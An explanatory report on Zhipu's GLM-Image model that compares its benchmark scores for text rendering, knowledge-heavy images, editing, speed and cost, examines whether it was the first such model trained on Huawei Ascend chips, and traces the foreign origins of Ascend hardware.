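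Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *WeGenBench* that vision-language models often accept incorrect lettering. Their test uses both a vision-language model and conventional text recognition. It also covers layout more thoroughly, with 604 of its 1,000 Chinese text prompts specifying where the writing should go.

Even an accurate transcription of the text doesn't measure how good the writing looks. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that the faster version of its model produced visible flaws in dense text but still scored highly on LongText-Bench. It recommends adding human judgements or measures of visual quality. For GLM-Image, people who haven't seen the prompts could copy out the text and mark any malformed characters.

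### How do newer models compare?

GLM-Image's scores were unusually high when it came out. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, an April 2026 survey, puts most leading developers' CVTG-2K scores between 0.83 and 0.87. By May, several newer models had matched or passed GLM-Image on at least one test.

| Model | CVTG-2K | LongText-Bench, English | LongText-Bench, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image | 0.912 | 0.952 | 0.979 |
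| SenseNova-U1 | 0.940 | – | – |
| HiDream-O1-Image-Pro | 0.922 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| HiDream-O1-Image | 0.913 | 0.979 | 0.978 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.961 |
| LLaDA-Image | 0.875 | 0.923 | 0.913 |
| JoyAI-Image | 0.874 | 0.963 | 0.963 |

The figures come from *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), *SenseNova-U1* (2026), *JoyAI-Image* (2026), *LLaDA-Image* and *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation*. Developers reported most of these scores for their own models, so small differences between rows mean little.

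HiDream-O1-Image, the most technically interesting rival, has 8 billion parameters, half as many as GLM-Image. It works directly on pixels, without a separate text encoder or a compressed version of the picture. It still matches GLM-Image on CVTG-2K and at writing Chinese text, and beats it at writing English text. GLM-Image's two-part design is therefore not the only way to get accurate text.

The best models are also better at writing several pieces of text in one image. The April survey found that every system got worse as the number of text regions increased. But *HiDream-O1-Image* reports a word accuracy for GPT Image 2 of 0.8904 with two regions and 0.9044 with five.

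A high score on one test doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. SenseNova-U1 has the highest CVTG-2K score in the table but scored only 0.859 on LongText-Bench in a November comparison in *WeLM-Image*. Two closed models led that comparison, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0 at 0.980 and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 at 0.972. The best open model, a version of ERNIE-Image, scored 0.967, and GLM-Image scored 0.942.

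Developers can also improve the text without replacing the image model. The generator in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* scored 0.841 on CVTG-2K by itself and 0.925 when OpenAI's GPT-6 directed it. The higher score beats GLM-Image's but requires a much larger system than one image model.

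## How good is it at knowledge-heavy images and at pictures in general?

Knowledge-heavy images, such as a labelled diagram of the water cycle, a recipe in illustrated steps or a business slide, have to inform as well as look good. They need accurate content, a correct layout and legible text, and a model can get one of these right without the others. A water-cycle diagram might have perfect lettering but show rain rising from the sea, or it might name every stage correctly but put a label on the wrong arrow.

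Zhipu claims in its English technical post that GLM-Image has a significant advantage in knowledge-heavy images, and that its general picture quality is in line with mainstream diffusion models. The first claim is plausible, because the generator began as a language model and had already learned many facts from text. But Zhipu published no results from a test designed to measure knowledge. Its evidence is text-rendering scores and selected examples. *Refining Words in Pictures* reproduces sample images, including diagrams of the water cycle and of sorting rubbish. These show that the model can produce such diagrams, but not how often it gets them right.

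### Zhipu's own scores

The closest thing to a knowledge test in Zhipu's tables is the reasoning score from OneIG-Bench, which also grades models on following the prompt, writing text, imitating styles and producing varied pictures. The reasoning prompts ask for something the model has to know or work out, and software measures how closely the picture matches a written answer. GLM-Image scored 0.298 in English, below Seedream 4.5's 0.35. These are similarity scores, so 0.298 doesn't mean 30 per cent of the facts were right.

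GLM-Image's overall English score on OneIG was 0.528. In *BizGenEval*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) list higher scores for two open models, Z-Image (0.546) and Qwen-Image (0.539), and for OpenAI's GPT Image 1 (0.533). They also warn that small differences in OneIG scores can hide large gaps in ability.

Zhipu reported two tests of how well a model follows detailed instructions. DPG-Bench uses long prompts that describe several objects and their properties, and a vision model answers questions about the resulting picture. GLM-Image scored 84.78 out of 100, while *FlashAR* reports 86.74 for the open model Emu3.5. TIIF-Bench gives short and long versions of the same instructions, and GLM-Image scored about 81. Several open and closed models scored higher on each test.

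By these scores, GLM-Image was somewhat behind the mainstream models of January 2026. General scores also can't replace a test of knowledge. *KnowVis* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image 2.0 and FLUX.2 Pro followed instructions well and made good-looking pictures, but were still well behind the best model at getting facts about the world right.

### Slides, charts and scientific figures

BizGenEval is the most demanding independent test of GLM-Image on knowledge-heavy images. A team from Microsoft and three Chinese universities used it to test 26 models on slides, charts, posters, web pages and scientific figures. They wrote 400 prompts and, for each picture, ten easy and ten hard yes-or-no questions, 8,000 in all. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions. In a check on five other models, its answers agreed with people's 91 per cent of the time.

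The scoring is severe. For each set of ten questions, a picture receives

score = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × number of wrong answers)

so five mistakes are enough for a zero. GLM-Image averaged 15.3 out of 100 on the easy questions and 1.4 on the hard ones, which put it 18th. Google's Nano Banana Pro came first with 93.7 and 76.7. The table gives the scores on the easy questions for each ability.

| Ability | GLM-Image | Qwen-Image-2512 | Nano Banana Pro |
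|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 43.2 | 70.6 | 91.2 |
| Colours, shapes and counts | 13.4 | 47.8 | 92.2 |
| Text | 4.4 | 39.2 | 95.0 |
| Knowledge | 0.4 | 6.4 | 96.2 |

GLM-Image did best on web pages, posters and slides, scoring 22 to 28 points on the easy questions. It scored 1.5 on scientific figures and 0.5 on charts.

The text score is surprisingly far below Qwen-Image-2512's, given GLM-Image's results on CVTG-2K and LongText-Bench. The amount of text probably explains the gap. CVTG-2K asks for about eight words per picture, whereas many BizGenEval prompts run to hundreds of words and reproduce a whole page. Fitting that many words in one picture makes the text small, and text that small covers only a few of GLM-Image's tokens. Its good text scores therefore apply to a poster with several lines of text, but not to a crowded slide.

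The knowledge score is even lower, averaging 0.4 over 100 pictures. The prompts cover physics, chemistry, mathematics, history and the arts, and leave out the facts that the questions check. One prompt asks for a slide about "elephant toothpaste", a foaming chemistry demonstration, with a balanced equation and a table of catalysts. The model has to know that manganese dioxide works faster than yeast. An average that low means at least 98 of the pictures scored zero, because GLM-Image got half or more of the easy questions wrong in each.

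GLM-Image may still have the knowledge. A judge can't give credit for a correct equation if it's illegible, and the text score suggests this happened often. Expanding the prompt with GLM-4.7 could also have supplied the equation before the image model started. Li and colleagues at Microsoft used the default settings from each developer's documentation, which may not have included this step. A lack of expansion is less likely to explain the scores on layout and text, because those prompts already described the page in detail.

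*Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* tested Nvidia's open image generator on WISE, which measures whether pictures reflect facts that the prompt only implies. The generator scored 46.3 by itself and 88.6 when an AI agent did the reasoning and gathered context, slightly above Nano Banana Pro's 87.6. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the agent's various abilities. Without such help, Qwen-Image scored 51.0 and Z-Image 45.3, so weak factual knowledge is common among open generators. GLM-4.7 could correct many of GLM-Image's factual errors if GLM-Image responds to help in the same way, but it couldn't make tiny labels legible.

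### When the model receives all the facts

*ChartGalaxy++* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that requires little knowledge. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the design company Canva, gave 11 models complete descriptions of 1,000 infographics, listing the text, pictures and shapes in each, how they were grouped and where they went. Infographics in the full collection have about 72 such elements on average. Software then extracted the same kind of list from each generated picture and compared it with the original description.

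GLM-Image scored 35.9 out of 100 for reproducing the elements, ranking tenth of the 11 models. Ideogram 4 was the best open model at 63.1, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst came first at 69.3. GLM-Image scored 19.1 for the accuracy of its text and 14.0 for the spatial relationships between elements. Its weaknesses therefore go beyond missing facts, since the test only required it to copy and arrange content from its prompt.

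The format may have put GLM-Image at a disadvantage. Ideogram 4 accepts structured descriptions, while GLM-Image received the structure as part of an ordinary prompt. If that structure contained quotation marks around labels such as "type" or "color", GLM-Image's software would have sent those words to the Glyph Encoder as text to draw. HiDream-O1-Image came last with 18.7 despite its excellent scores on ordinary text tests, which also suggests that the unusual prompts affected the ranking. A fairer test would describe each infographic in plain sentences and put quotation marks only around the words to be drawn.

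### Pictures in general

The largest study of GLM-Image's general quality comes from a team at Alibaba, a competitor. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,000 prompts, each in Chinese and English. Half the prompts were short and half were long, and their subjects ranged from graphic design to storyboards. Expert reviewers rated the pictures from 1 to 10. GLM-Image came last with an average of 2.40, just behind the original Qwen-Image at 2.70. Qwen-Image-2512 scored 5.45 and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 9.10.

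The team also trained an AI judge on more than 130,000 pictures that 80 art-school graduates had labelled. It checks up to 56 details in each picture and scores each one 0 for a failure, 60 for a pass or 100 for excellence. With Chinese prompts, GLM-Image again came last, at 48.19, but only 0.07 points behind Kling Image 2.1. GPT Image 2 led with 64.69. A model that passed four checks in five and never excelled would score 48, so GLM-Image's typical picture was passable in most respects, which is a much better result than the expert ratings suggest.

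The judge's scores offer limited support for Zhipu's claim about knowledge. In "real-world fidelity", which includes world knowledge, GLM-Image ranked 16th, ahead of HunyuanImage 3.0 and the original Qwen-Image. It scored lowest of all for matching the prompt. The experts, however, put it last in real-world fidelity too.

Alibaba chose the prompts, built the judge, and benefits when a rival does badly. But its own original Qwen-Image also finished near the bottom, and its newest model, Qwen-Image 2.0 Pro, came fifth, behind models from OpenAI and Google. Bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between 2.40 and 5.45. The lack of prompt expansion might explain some of it, especially for the 500 short prompts.

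A smaller result supports this. *FlashAR* tested the unmodified GLM-Image on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether simple scenes contain the requested objects, in the right number and colours. GLM-Image scored 70.3 per cent overall, compared with 80.5 per cent for Emu3.5 in the same paper. It almost always drew a single requested object, but it drew the right number of objects only 45 per cent of the time and gave two objects their correct colours 44 per cent of the time. These mistakes matter in a recipe or diagram, where such details have to be correct.

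Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks models by public vote. Users see two pictures made from the same prompt and choose one without knowing which models made them. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, and the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often each wins. In June 2026, GPT Image 2 had a rating of 1,339 from 11,488 comparisons. The three best open models were Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image at 1,230, HiDream-O1-Image-Dev at 1,187 and ERNIE-Image at 1,167. GLM-Image wasn't among these three. A model rated below 1,167 should win at most 27 per cent of its comparisons with GPT Image 2.

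Later ratings aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. After OpenAI's September releases, Artificial Analysis listed GPT Image 2 at 1,171, down 168 points. The drop probably reflects a change in the scale more than in users' tastes. Voters also favor attractive pictures and may not notice a false label in a diagram.

A hands-on test can check for that. In July 2026, Liang Bingjian of the Chinese technology site Leiphone asked HiDream-O1-Image for a water-cycle diagram for secondary-school pupils, with arrows and short Chinese labels. Four of the five diagrams were correct, and in the fifth the groundwater flowed the wrong way. Five pictures are too few to rank models, but the task tests facts, layout and text together. Anyone with access to GLM-Image could repeat the test on it with a hundred pictures for about ten yuan.

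### Editing

GLM-Image tends to change too little when it edits a picture. *GEditBench v2* (2026) compares 16 editing models and cites GLM-Image and Bagel, another open model, as examples of "under-editing", in which a model keeps the original intact partly by failing to carry out the instruction.

GLM-Image's guidance may contribute to this because it makes the new picture look more like the old one. That helps when the user wants to change only a date on a poster, but it could hinder larger changes. Repeating the same edits with weaker guidance from the old picture could test this explanation.

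### Memory, speed and price

Zhipu first advised developers to use a single accelerator with more than 80 gigabytes of memory, or several smaller ones. That ruled out almost every home computer. Memory use peaked at about 38 gigabytes in Zhipu's H100 measurements, which is much lower but still more than most gaming cards have.

A smaller, independent conversion of GLM-Image runs on Apple computers. According to its notes, *GLM-Image — Core AI*, it stores most parameters in one byte each instead of two and takes up about 19.7 gigabytes on disk. An M4 Max, one of Apple's faster laptop chips, needs about four and a half minutes to make a 1,024-pixel picture with 20 decoder steps, or two and a half minutes with 12. A 512-pixel picture takes about a minute. The conversion leaves out the Glyph Encoder, so it can't reliably write text, and text is the main reason to choose GLM-Image.

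The generator produces about 36 tokens a second on that chip, so the 1,280 tokens for a square picture should take roughly 36 seconds. The decoder must account for most of the remaining time. On the Ascend chip in the early LMSYS test, the generator was slower than the decoder, so the best way to speed up GLM-Image depends on the machine.

*FlashAR* offers a large speedup on machines where the generator is slow. It adds a second predictor that works down the columns alongside GLM-Image's usual row-by-row one, and trains the model to combine the two predictions. The model can then produce all the tokens along a diagonal at once, because each one depends only on earlier diagonals. A grid of 32 by 32 tokens needs 63 rounds instead of 1,024.

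Extra training on 40 million tokens cut the time per picture on an Nvidia H20 from 110 seconds to 8.9. The GenEval score dropped slightly, from 70.3 to 69.0, with the largest loss in placing objects correctly. Tokens on the same diagonal can't depend on each other, which might also damage the strokes of small characters. The team didn't report a text-rendering test for GLM-Image that would show whether it does.

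The new time probably covers only the generator. For a 1,024-pixel picture, the 7-billion-parameter decoder runs 100 times on 4,096 patches, at about two operations per parameter per patch. That comes to 5.7 × 10¹⁵ operations, which would take nearly 40 seconds even at the H20's peak speed of 148 teraflops. Users would need fewer decoder steps as well as a faster generator to finish a picture in 10 seconds.

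Customers of Zhipu's paid service don't have to worry about memory, and they pay 1.5 US cents per picture, or $15 per thousand. Artificial Analysis lists $60 per thousand for Grok Imagine Image 2.0 and $211 for GPT Image 2 at high quality, so a customer could make 14 attempts with GLM-Image for the price of one with GPT Image 2. That's a good bargain for a simple poster, where a bad result is obvious, but less attractive for a scientific diagram, because someone has to check the facts in every attempt.

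### Its place among open models in late 2026

In general use, GLM-Image ranks in the middle or lower part of the open models that researchers have compared with it.

| Test | Published | Place among all models | Place among open models | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BizGenEval, hard questions | March 2026 | 18th of 26 | 9th of 16 | Emu3.5 |
| Qwen-Image-Bench, expert ratings | May 2026 | 18th of 18 | 4th of 4 | Qwen-Image-2512 |
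| ChartGalaxy++, elements reproduced | November 2026 | 10th of 11 | 6th of 7 | Ideogram 4 |

The tests differ too much to measure a decline over the year. The researchers also mostly compared GLM-Image with prominent models, which makes a low rank more likely. BizGenEval included older models, and GLM-Image beat several well-known ones, such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It also beat Tencent's X-Omni, the model closest to it in design, by 15.3 to 9.4 on the easy questions.

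Developers now have many newer open models. In November, *WeLM-Image* included nine open editing models in its comparison, among them HiDream-O1-Image and FLUX.2-dev, but not GLM-Image. The Chinese company MiniMax released another open image model, H3-Image, the same month, according to a news round-up by 殷 (2026) in *AI进化速递*. GLM-Image remains a reasonable choice for cheap posters with a few lines of Chinese text, particularly for companies that want to run it themselves under a permissive licence. For dense slides, charts or scientific figures, the independent results favour other models.

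## Was it the first model of its kind trained on Chinese chips?

Chinese researchers had been training large models on Huawei's chips for almost five years when Zhipu released GLM-Image, so the claim to be first depends on its qualifiers. These vary even within MindSpore's announcement. The title describes GLM-Image as the first among open, multimodal, state-of-the-art models. The opening paragraph omits "multimodal", which widens the claim to the first state-of-the-art model of any kind to complete its training on a Chinese system.

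### Earlier language models

The clearest early case is PanGu-α, a family of Chinese language models with up to 207 billion parameters. Zeng, Ren and colleagues trained the models with MindSpore on a cluster of 2,048 Ascend 910 chips (*PanGu-α*, 2021). Peng Cheng Laboratory (PCNL), a research institute in Shenzhen, led the project with Huawei and Peking University. PCNL's *PanGu-α Introduction* says the whole training process used domestic hardware and software, much as Zhipu said of GLM-Image in 2026. It links to downloads of the versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, but not the largest.

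The laboratory had less evidence that PanGu-α was state of the art. The smallest version did better than CPM, another Chinese model of the same size, on 14 of 16 tasks when the models received several examples. The laboratory was still evaluating the largest version.

*PanGu-Σ* (2023) reports a Huawei model with 1.085 trillion parameters, trained on 512 Ascend 910 chips over 100 days. The model started with parameters from its predecessor, PanGu-α, which was also trained on Ascend. Zhipu hasn't shown that GLM-4-9B-0414, the language model inside GLM-Image, was trained on Ascend.

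Huawei's training runs became much larger in 2025. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a 135-billion-parameter language model that the company trained from scratch on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips. It reports a model FLOPs utilisation of over 50 per cent. The engineers divided the model's 94 layers between groups of chips, which often had to wait for each other's results. Rearranging the work cut this idle time from 30 to 7 per cent.

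Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 270 times the earlier estimate for pre-training GLM-Image's generator. If the chips were 910Bs running at half their peak speed, the run would have taken 75 to 97 days. At that rate, the same cluster could have pre-trained the generator in under nine hours.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes an even larger model, with 718 billion parameters, which Huawei trained on about 6,000 chips. The model is sparse, meaning it uses only some of its parameters for each token. This makes it harder to train efficiently, because the chips have to send each token to the ones that hold the parameters it needs. Before training, Huawei used a simulator to search about 10,000 designs for one that suited the 910B. Utilisation rose from 18.9 per cent on 4,000 chips to 30 per cent on 6,000, and each chip's throughput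 rose from about 150 tokens a second to 240. Huawei says the model performs about as well as DeepSeek R1, then a leading open model, and that Ascend can handle every stage of training.

Another large developer, state-owned China Telecom, had switched to Ascend. It trained an early TeleChat model on 640 Nvidia A100s but used 8,000 Ascend chips and MindSpore for the next generation, according to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*. Those models, from July 2025, have 35 billion or 115 billion parameters and open weights.

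TeleChat3-MoE followed on 30 December 2025, two weeks before GLM-Image. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes models with 105 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, trained "end-to-end" on as many as 8,192 Ascend chips. The paper also shows that training a model on Ascend doesn't rule out using other chips to check the work. Before one large run, the engineers found that the model's error started at the same value on two hardware platforms but then diverged. They traced the difference to the software's inconsistent use of weight decay, which pulls parameters slightly towards zero during training. China Telecom has continued to use Ascend since then, most recently for Xing 4, the subject of *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026).

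Researchers had also used Chinese processors other than Ascend. In *BaGuaLu*, a Tsinghua group trained very large models on the Sunway supercomputer, more as a computing experiment than to make a useful product.

tech360.tv also listed iFlytek, a company known for speech recognition, among the early users of domestic chips, but its best-documented case is too recent to count. In October 2026 the company said it had built its Spark-X2.6 language model with fully domestic computing, as Zhang (2026), in *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model*, reports.

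### Earlier multimodal models

These language models don't refute a claim about multimodal ones, but Zidong Taichu might. The Chinese Academy of Sciences released it in July 2021 as a model that could take in text, images and speech and generate each from the others. MindSpore's *From Perception to Cognition* credits the Ascend platform and a computing centre in Wuhan, and says the academy later opened up a 3.8-billion-parameter version for Ascend and MindSpore. MindSpore's *Zidong Taichu 2.0* credits the same hardware and framework for the 2023 successor.

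Neither article gives the number of chips or plainly states that all the training ran on them. *OPT* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the same institute, describes a model for text, images and audio that was trained on four Nvidia V100s and produced pictures just 64 pixels wide. Wang Jinqiao, who later spoke for Zidong Taichu at a Huawei event, co-wrote the paper. OPT may have been only a prototype, with the full model trained on Ascend, but the institute did at least some of its multimodal research on Nvidia hardware.

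Huawei's MindVL, from September 2025, is a more serious candidate for the first such model. Chen and colleagues describe it as trained end to end on Ascend chips. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 86.5 on six tests of reading images and documents, against 86.4 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 80.7 for Zhipu's own GLM-4.1V-9B. The 671-billion-parameter version did well on documents and charts but trailed the best models on several reasoning tests.

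The stronger of two possible objections to counting MindVL is that it takes pictures as input and answers in text, while GLM-Image makes pictures. But the word "multimodal" covers both. The other objection is that MindVL started with trained models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, so Huawei didn't do all the training itself. That rule would also exclude GLM-Image, which started from an existing language model.

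Baidu's Qianfan-VL, also from September 2025, weakens the claim further. It is another family of image-reading models, with open weights, and Baidu said it trained them on its own Kunlun chips. In June 2025, the Peking University group behind the open video generator Open-Sora Plan reported training a version on Ascend chips.

### Zhipu's own history with Ascend

Researchers close to Zhipu had worked with Ascend chips long before GLM-Image. In early 2022, Tang Jie's group at Tsinghua was short of computing power for a planned language model with 130 billion parameters. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports that the team tested its code on Ascend 910 chips, two other Chinese platforms and Nvidia's platform. Some basic operations ran slowly on long vectors, and several problems kept training from converging, but the team eventually got its code to run on all four.

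The team then did the real training on Nvidia chips. In late April, Zhipu offered the use of 96 servers with eight A100s each, and training began on 6 May. The team seems to have used the machines it was given, and the paper doesn't present this as a judgment on Ascend.

In the same year, Tsinghua and Zhipu did complete a model on Ascend, the 13-billion-parameter code-writing model CodeGeeX. They trained it on 1,536 Ascend 910 chips with Huawei's MindSpore framework and released its weights. GLM-Image therefore wasn't the first open model that Zhipu had helped train with Huawei's chips and framework. Zhipu returned to both after Huawei had spent several years improving them.

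### Which "first" survives?

The table lists the best-documented cases.

| Date | Model and developer | Type | Parameters | Chips | What ran on them | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | PanGu-α, Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei | Text | Up to 207 billion | 2,048 Ascend 910 | Whole training | Two smaller versions |
| 2021 | Zidong Taichu, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Text, images, speech | Over 100 billion | Ascend, number unknown | Unclear | Reportedly a 3.8-billion version |
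| 2022 | CodeGeeX, Tsinghua and Zhipu | Program code | 13 billion | 1,536 Ascend 910 | Pre-training | Yes |
| 2023 | PanGu-Σ, Huawei | Text | 1.085 trillion | 512 Ascend 910 | Training that continued from PanGu-α | Unclear |
| April 2025 | Pangu Ultra, Huawei | Text | 135 billion | 8,192 Ascend | Whole training | No, customers only |
| May 2025 | Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei | Text | 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascend | Whole training | Unclear |
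| July 2025 | TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1, China Telecom | Text | 35 or 115 billion | 8,000 Ascend | Whole training | Yes |
| September 2025 | MindVL, Huawei | Reads images | 8 or 671 billion | Ascend, number unknown | Multimodal training of existing models | Unclear |
| December 2025 | TeleChat3-MoE, China Telecom and Huawei | Text | 105 billion to 1.1 trillion | Up to 8,192 Ascend | Whole training | Yes, according to its developers |
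| January 2026 | GLM-Image, Zhipu | Makes images | 16 billion | Ascend, number unknown | At least the generator's image training | Yes |

The broadest press claims are wrong. eWeek's headline called GLM-Image the first major model trained fully on Huawei's chips, but Pangu Ultra MoE was 45 times as large and eight months older. The same cases rule out the claim that GLM-Image was the first major AI model trained without American hardware. Both claims are still wrong if "major" refers to the developer, since Huawei and China Telecom are far bigger companies than Zhipu.

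MindSpore's version of the claim, which leaves out "multimodal", is wrong by Huawei's own account. In April 2025, Huawei said that Pangu Ultra advanced the state of the art among dense language models, which use all their parameters for every token. If leading one category is enough to make a model state of the art, Pangu Ultra qualified nine months before GLM-Image.

A stricter definition that counts only top models would exclude GLM-Image as well as the Pangu and TeleChat models. In June, five months after GLM-Image's release, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips.

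Zhipu's claim is stronger if it covers only open models, because Huawei kept Pangu Ultra for its customers. TeleChat's weights were open, but its claim to be state of the art was weaker. China Telecom reported that TeleChat's T1 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini, both about a year old by then. MindVL and Qianfan-VL still leave Zhipu's claim about multimodal models in doubt, unless it meant only models that generate images.

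The Decoder's claim that GLM-Image was the first open image model trained entirely on Chinese hardware is also doubtful. The small version of Zidong Taichu may have come earlier, and in 2022 Huawei released Wukong-Huahua, an open text-to-image model built with MindSpore and Ascend. Whether GLM-Image was trained entirely on Chinese hardware depends on which chips Zhipu used to train the decoder.

Among the known cases, though, GLM-Image is the first open image generator with at least the larger of its two parts trained on Chinese chips to reach the leading group of open models on a recognised benchmark. The benchmark matters because MindSpore bases its "state of the art" claim on tests of writing text inside pictures, and GLM-Image was behind other open models in general quality. There may also be an earlier example, since many developers don't say which chips they used.

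### Does it matter that Zhipu isn't Huawei?

A model trained by Zhipu can be better evidence for the quality of Huawei's chips than a larger training run by Huawei. Huawei sells the chips, so it gains from a successful demonstration even if the training was slow and expensive. It can also assign the engineers who designed the hardware to fix every problem. Zhipu earns its money from models, so a bad choice of hardware would delay its work and lose it customers. Its decision to use the chips suggests that they had become good enough for a company that doesn't sell them.

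GLM-Image also has open weights, so outsiders can test it, and several teams have, whereas they have to rely on Huawei's own claims about how good Pangu Ultra is. A state-owned company such as China Telecom may also have political reasons, largely unrelated to performance, to buy Chinese hardware.

But Huawei was also a partner in this training run. Zhipu's choice of Chinese chips wasn't entirely free, because the company was on the US Entity List. Days after its stock-market debut, it also had its own reasons to want a headline about Chinese technology.

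Huawei's involvement was also normal for such projects. It helped develop PanGu-α, and the TeleChat3-MoE report lists 17 authors who work at Huawei. One of them, Teng Su, appears to have been a lead author of the PanGu-α paper nearly five years earlier. The TeleChat2 report is unusual in listing only China Telecom's AI institute, although that team used Huawei's framework and presumably had technical support.

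TeleChat2 is therefore better evidence than GLM-Image that a developer can train a large model on Ascend without Huawei as a named partner, though GLM-Image more strongly suggests that a commercial AI company outside the state sector found the chips worth using. Neither model shows how an ordinary customer would manage without Huawei's engineers.

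## How Chinese is the hardware?

Zhipu's claim also depends on what makes a chip "domestic". Huawei designed the Ascend accelerators in the Atlas servers, but their manufacture is much less Chinese than their design. Investigators have found processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea in Ascend chips of the same generation, and China's own chip factories use foreign machines. The software combines Huawei's programs with international open-source projects.

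### From design to finished chip

An accelerator contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack consists of memory dies that together supply data very quickly. A packaging company mounts the logic and memory side by side on a base with dense wiring. The 910B has one logic die and four HBM stacks, and the 910C has twice as many of each.

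Huawei's leaders argued in June 2017 over whether to build a chip just for AI, according to Tencent Technology's summary of *昇腾崛起* (2026), a book about Ascend. They went ahead, but American sanctions later restricted the company's access to chip-design software. Even so, the US export-control agency, BIS, says in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10* (2025) that chips such as the 910B and 910C were probably designed with US software, made on equipment derived from US technology, or both. This is a legal presumption about a whole class of Chinese chips, and BIS didn't publish evidence about how Huawei designed each one.

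Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactured the original Ascend 910. From September 2020, TSMC needed an American licence to supply Huawei, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. Huawei turned to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, so it uses an older type and prints the finest layers in several passes. This is slower and causes more defects. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that one of these older machines, the NXT:1980 from the Dutch company ASML, can produce chips of the 910B's class, and that ASML may still sell it to some SMIC factories. They also report that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024 and created a company, SiCarrier, to copy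 foreign ones.

China is stronger in packaging, where companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience. But many of the tools for thinning, stacking and bonding silicon come from Japan, Austria and the Netherlands, according to a list by the research group Epoch AI. US export controls don't cover most of these tools.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a 910B chip made by TSMC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). TSMC had already cut off a client and informed Taiwan's government. Taiwanese officials described the unnamed client as an old customer and said shipments had stopped by 11 October, according to Fortune (2024).

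Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining equipment. A chip that Sophgo had ordered from TSMC matched the one in the 910B, according to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. In January 2025 the US government added Sophgo to the Entity List, on the same day as Zhipu. Reuters described the chip as illegally incorporated into Huawei's product, but the notice in the Federal Register (2025) refers only to "a risk of diversion to Huawei".

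Huawei told Bloomberg that it hadn't produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect. It didn't directly address whether it had obtained dies that another company ordered. TSMC said it obeyed the law, though by April 2025 it faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more, according to The Japan Times (2025). The match with Sophgo's order makes it unlikely that the dies were left over from before the sanctions.

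TrendForce reports that CSIS, a Washington research institute, cites sources who put the number of 910B dies at more than 2 million. Patel and colleagues put it above 2.9 million. Either number would be enough for at least a million 910Cs, before any losses in packaging.

TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C as well. The same samples contained an older type of HBM from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

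### Memory from South Korea

Huawei's suppliers bought much of this memory before US controls took full effect. The United States announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks in all, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks between the announcement and the deadline, and its Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei.

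Smugglers have since brought more Korean memory into China. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), which retells an investigation by The Information, describes one smuggler that designs processors too weak for data-centre use. Packaging firms outside China attach the memory to these decoy processors because US rules classify the package by its processor. Couriers then carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where technicians heat them to soften the solder and remove the memory.

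Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix added that it hadn't supplied Huawei since 2020. Both statements could be true even if middlemen resold the memory. The scale of the trade is unclear, since the investigation relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes.

### What was inside Zhipu's servers?

Zhipu's servers probably contain 910Bs, but outsiders can't tell who made the logic dies because Zhipu didn't name the production batch. The 910B that TechInsights opened came from an Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. The teardown shows that Huawei used TSMC dies in at least one product from the same A2 generation as Zhipu's Atlas 800T A2 servers. But SMIC also made Ascend dies, and different batches of the same server could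 contain dies from different suppliers.

Based on a rough count, the chips used to train GLM-Image quite likely contained TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. These chips needed about 2 million dies, and TSMC's supply could have covered all of them. But Huawei also used SMIC dies, and Zhipu may have rented servers built before 2024.

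The servers' high-bandwidth memory (HBM) almost certainly came from abroad, most likely from Samsung or SK Hynix. China's main memory maker, CXMT, had shipped little HBM by September 2025, four months before GLM-Image's release.

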